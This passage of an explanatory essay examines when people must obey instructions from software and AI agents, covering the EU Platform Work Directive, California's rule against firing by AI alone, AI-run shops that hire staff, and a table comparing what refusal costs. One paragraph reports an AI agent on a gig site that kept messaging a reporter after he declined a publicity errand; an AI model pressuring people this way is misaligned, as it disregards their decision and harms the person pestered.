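The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers people who find work through digital platforms such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026. The platform has to tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and what factors those systems use. Only a human may decide to suspend or close someone's account or end their contract.

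The worker also has a right to an explanation, and to written reasons for a serious decision. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

The Amsterdam case suggests that this last protection matters a great deal. Suppose a reviewer has to decide on 200 suspensions in an eight-hour shift, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each. If her manager also complains whenever she disagrees with the software, she will probably approve nearly all of them, and having a human make the decisions will make little difference to the drivers.

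The directive doesn't cover an ordinary warehouse whose staff have regular employment contracts, though the EU's general data protection law gives them some protection against fully automated decisions. California's 2026 law, which isn't limited to platforms, forbids employers to fire people by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, in October 2025.

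These laws do not restrict most instructions. Software may still tell a driver where to go and a warehouse worker which shelf to visit, and employees may still have a duty to obey. The laws mainly change what can happen to someone who refuses, because a person has to consider her case before she loses her work.

### AI agents that hire people

A ride-hailing company designs its software and decides what it is for, but an AI agent can choose for itself when it needs a human. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. When the shelves needed filling, Claude asked people from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, to restock them.

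Andon Labs took the idea further in 2026 with a shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna. The agent advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and chose whom to hire. Legally, though, the staff work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. Andon Labs has let Luna give instructions on its behalf, so if Luna tells an employee to rearrange the shelves, the employee probably has a duty to do it, as Sam the care worker did.

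RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, has a looser arrangement. AI agents can use it to offer people money for physical jobs, such as collecting a parcel. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, signed up and found little real work. One agent offered to pay him to deliver flowers to Anthropic, a job that turned out to be publicity for an AI start-up. When he didn't go, the agent kept messaging him. He ignored the messages and lost only the fee.

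It's hard to tell how many offers on such a site come from an AI agent pursuing its own plan and how many from a person using one to advertise. For someone considering a job, it matters more who will pay. An offer creates no duty, but a person who accepts one may owe the work to the other party. An AI agent can't be sued for unpaid wages, so if no person or company will admit to being its principal, a worker would be wise to turn the job down. If she accepted it and then changed her mind, she probably wouldn't owe anyone anything.

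### What refusing costs

The machines differ in who is behind their instructions and in what happens to people who don't follow them:

| Machine | Who stands behind the instruction | What refusal costs | Is there a duty to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder robot | Health workers who can only advise | Perhaps worse health, and a phone call | Ordinarily no |
| AI prescription service in Utah | The company and a named doctor | Perhaps worse health | No |
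| TCAS | Aviation authorities and the law | Possibly a collision, and an investigation | Yes, unless complying would endanger the aircraft |
| Ride-hailing app | The company, which may deny being an employer | Lost fares, a lockout or a closed account | Depends on the contract |
| Warehouse software | The employer | A warning or dismissal | Usually, within the job and the law |
| AI agent offering casual work | Often unclear | The fee | Not before accepting |

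What a person loses by refusing an instruction is a poor guide to whether she had a duty to obey it. A ride-hailing driver can lose income for turning down trips she never agreed to take. A pilot who ignores a TCAS instruction has failed in a serious duty, even if the other aircraft happens to miss and she suffers nothing.

It also matters who or what causes the bad consequences of disobeying. If Ruth skips her tablet, any harm comes from her illness, and the robot has only told her about it. If a driver declines a trip, the company that wants her to accept it imposes the lockout. That makes the app's instruction more like the robber's threat, except that a company may sometimes be entitled to impose a penalty the driver agreed to. A home robot's reminders would become more like the app's instructions if an insurer began charging for missed doses, even if their wording stayed the same.

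The time available affects how people can be protected. A pilot can't appeal against "Climb, climb", so engineers and regulators have to do nearly all the checking before she takes off. A driver who loses her account has time for a review, but she may be unable to pay her rent if she waits two weeks without an income. Ruth can ring her pharmacist before she decides.
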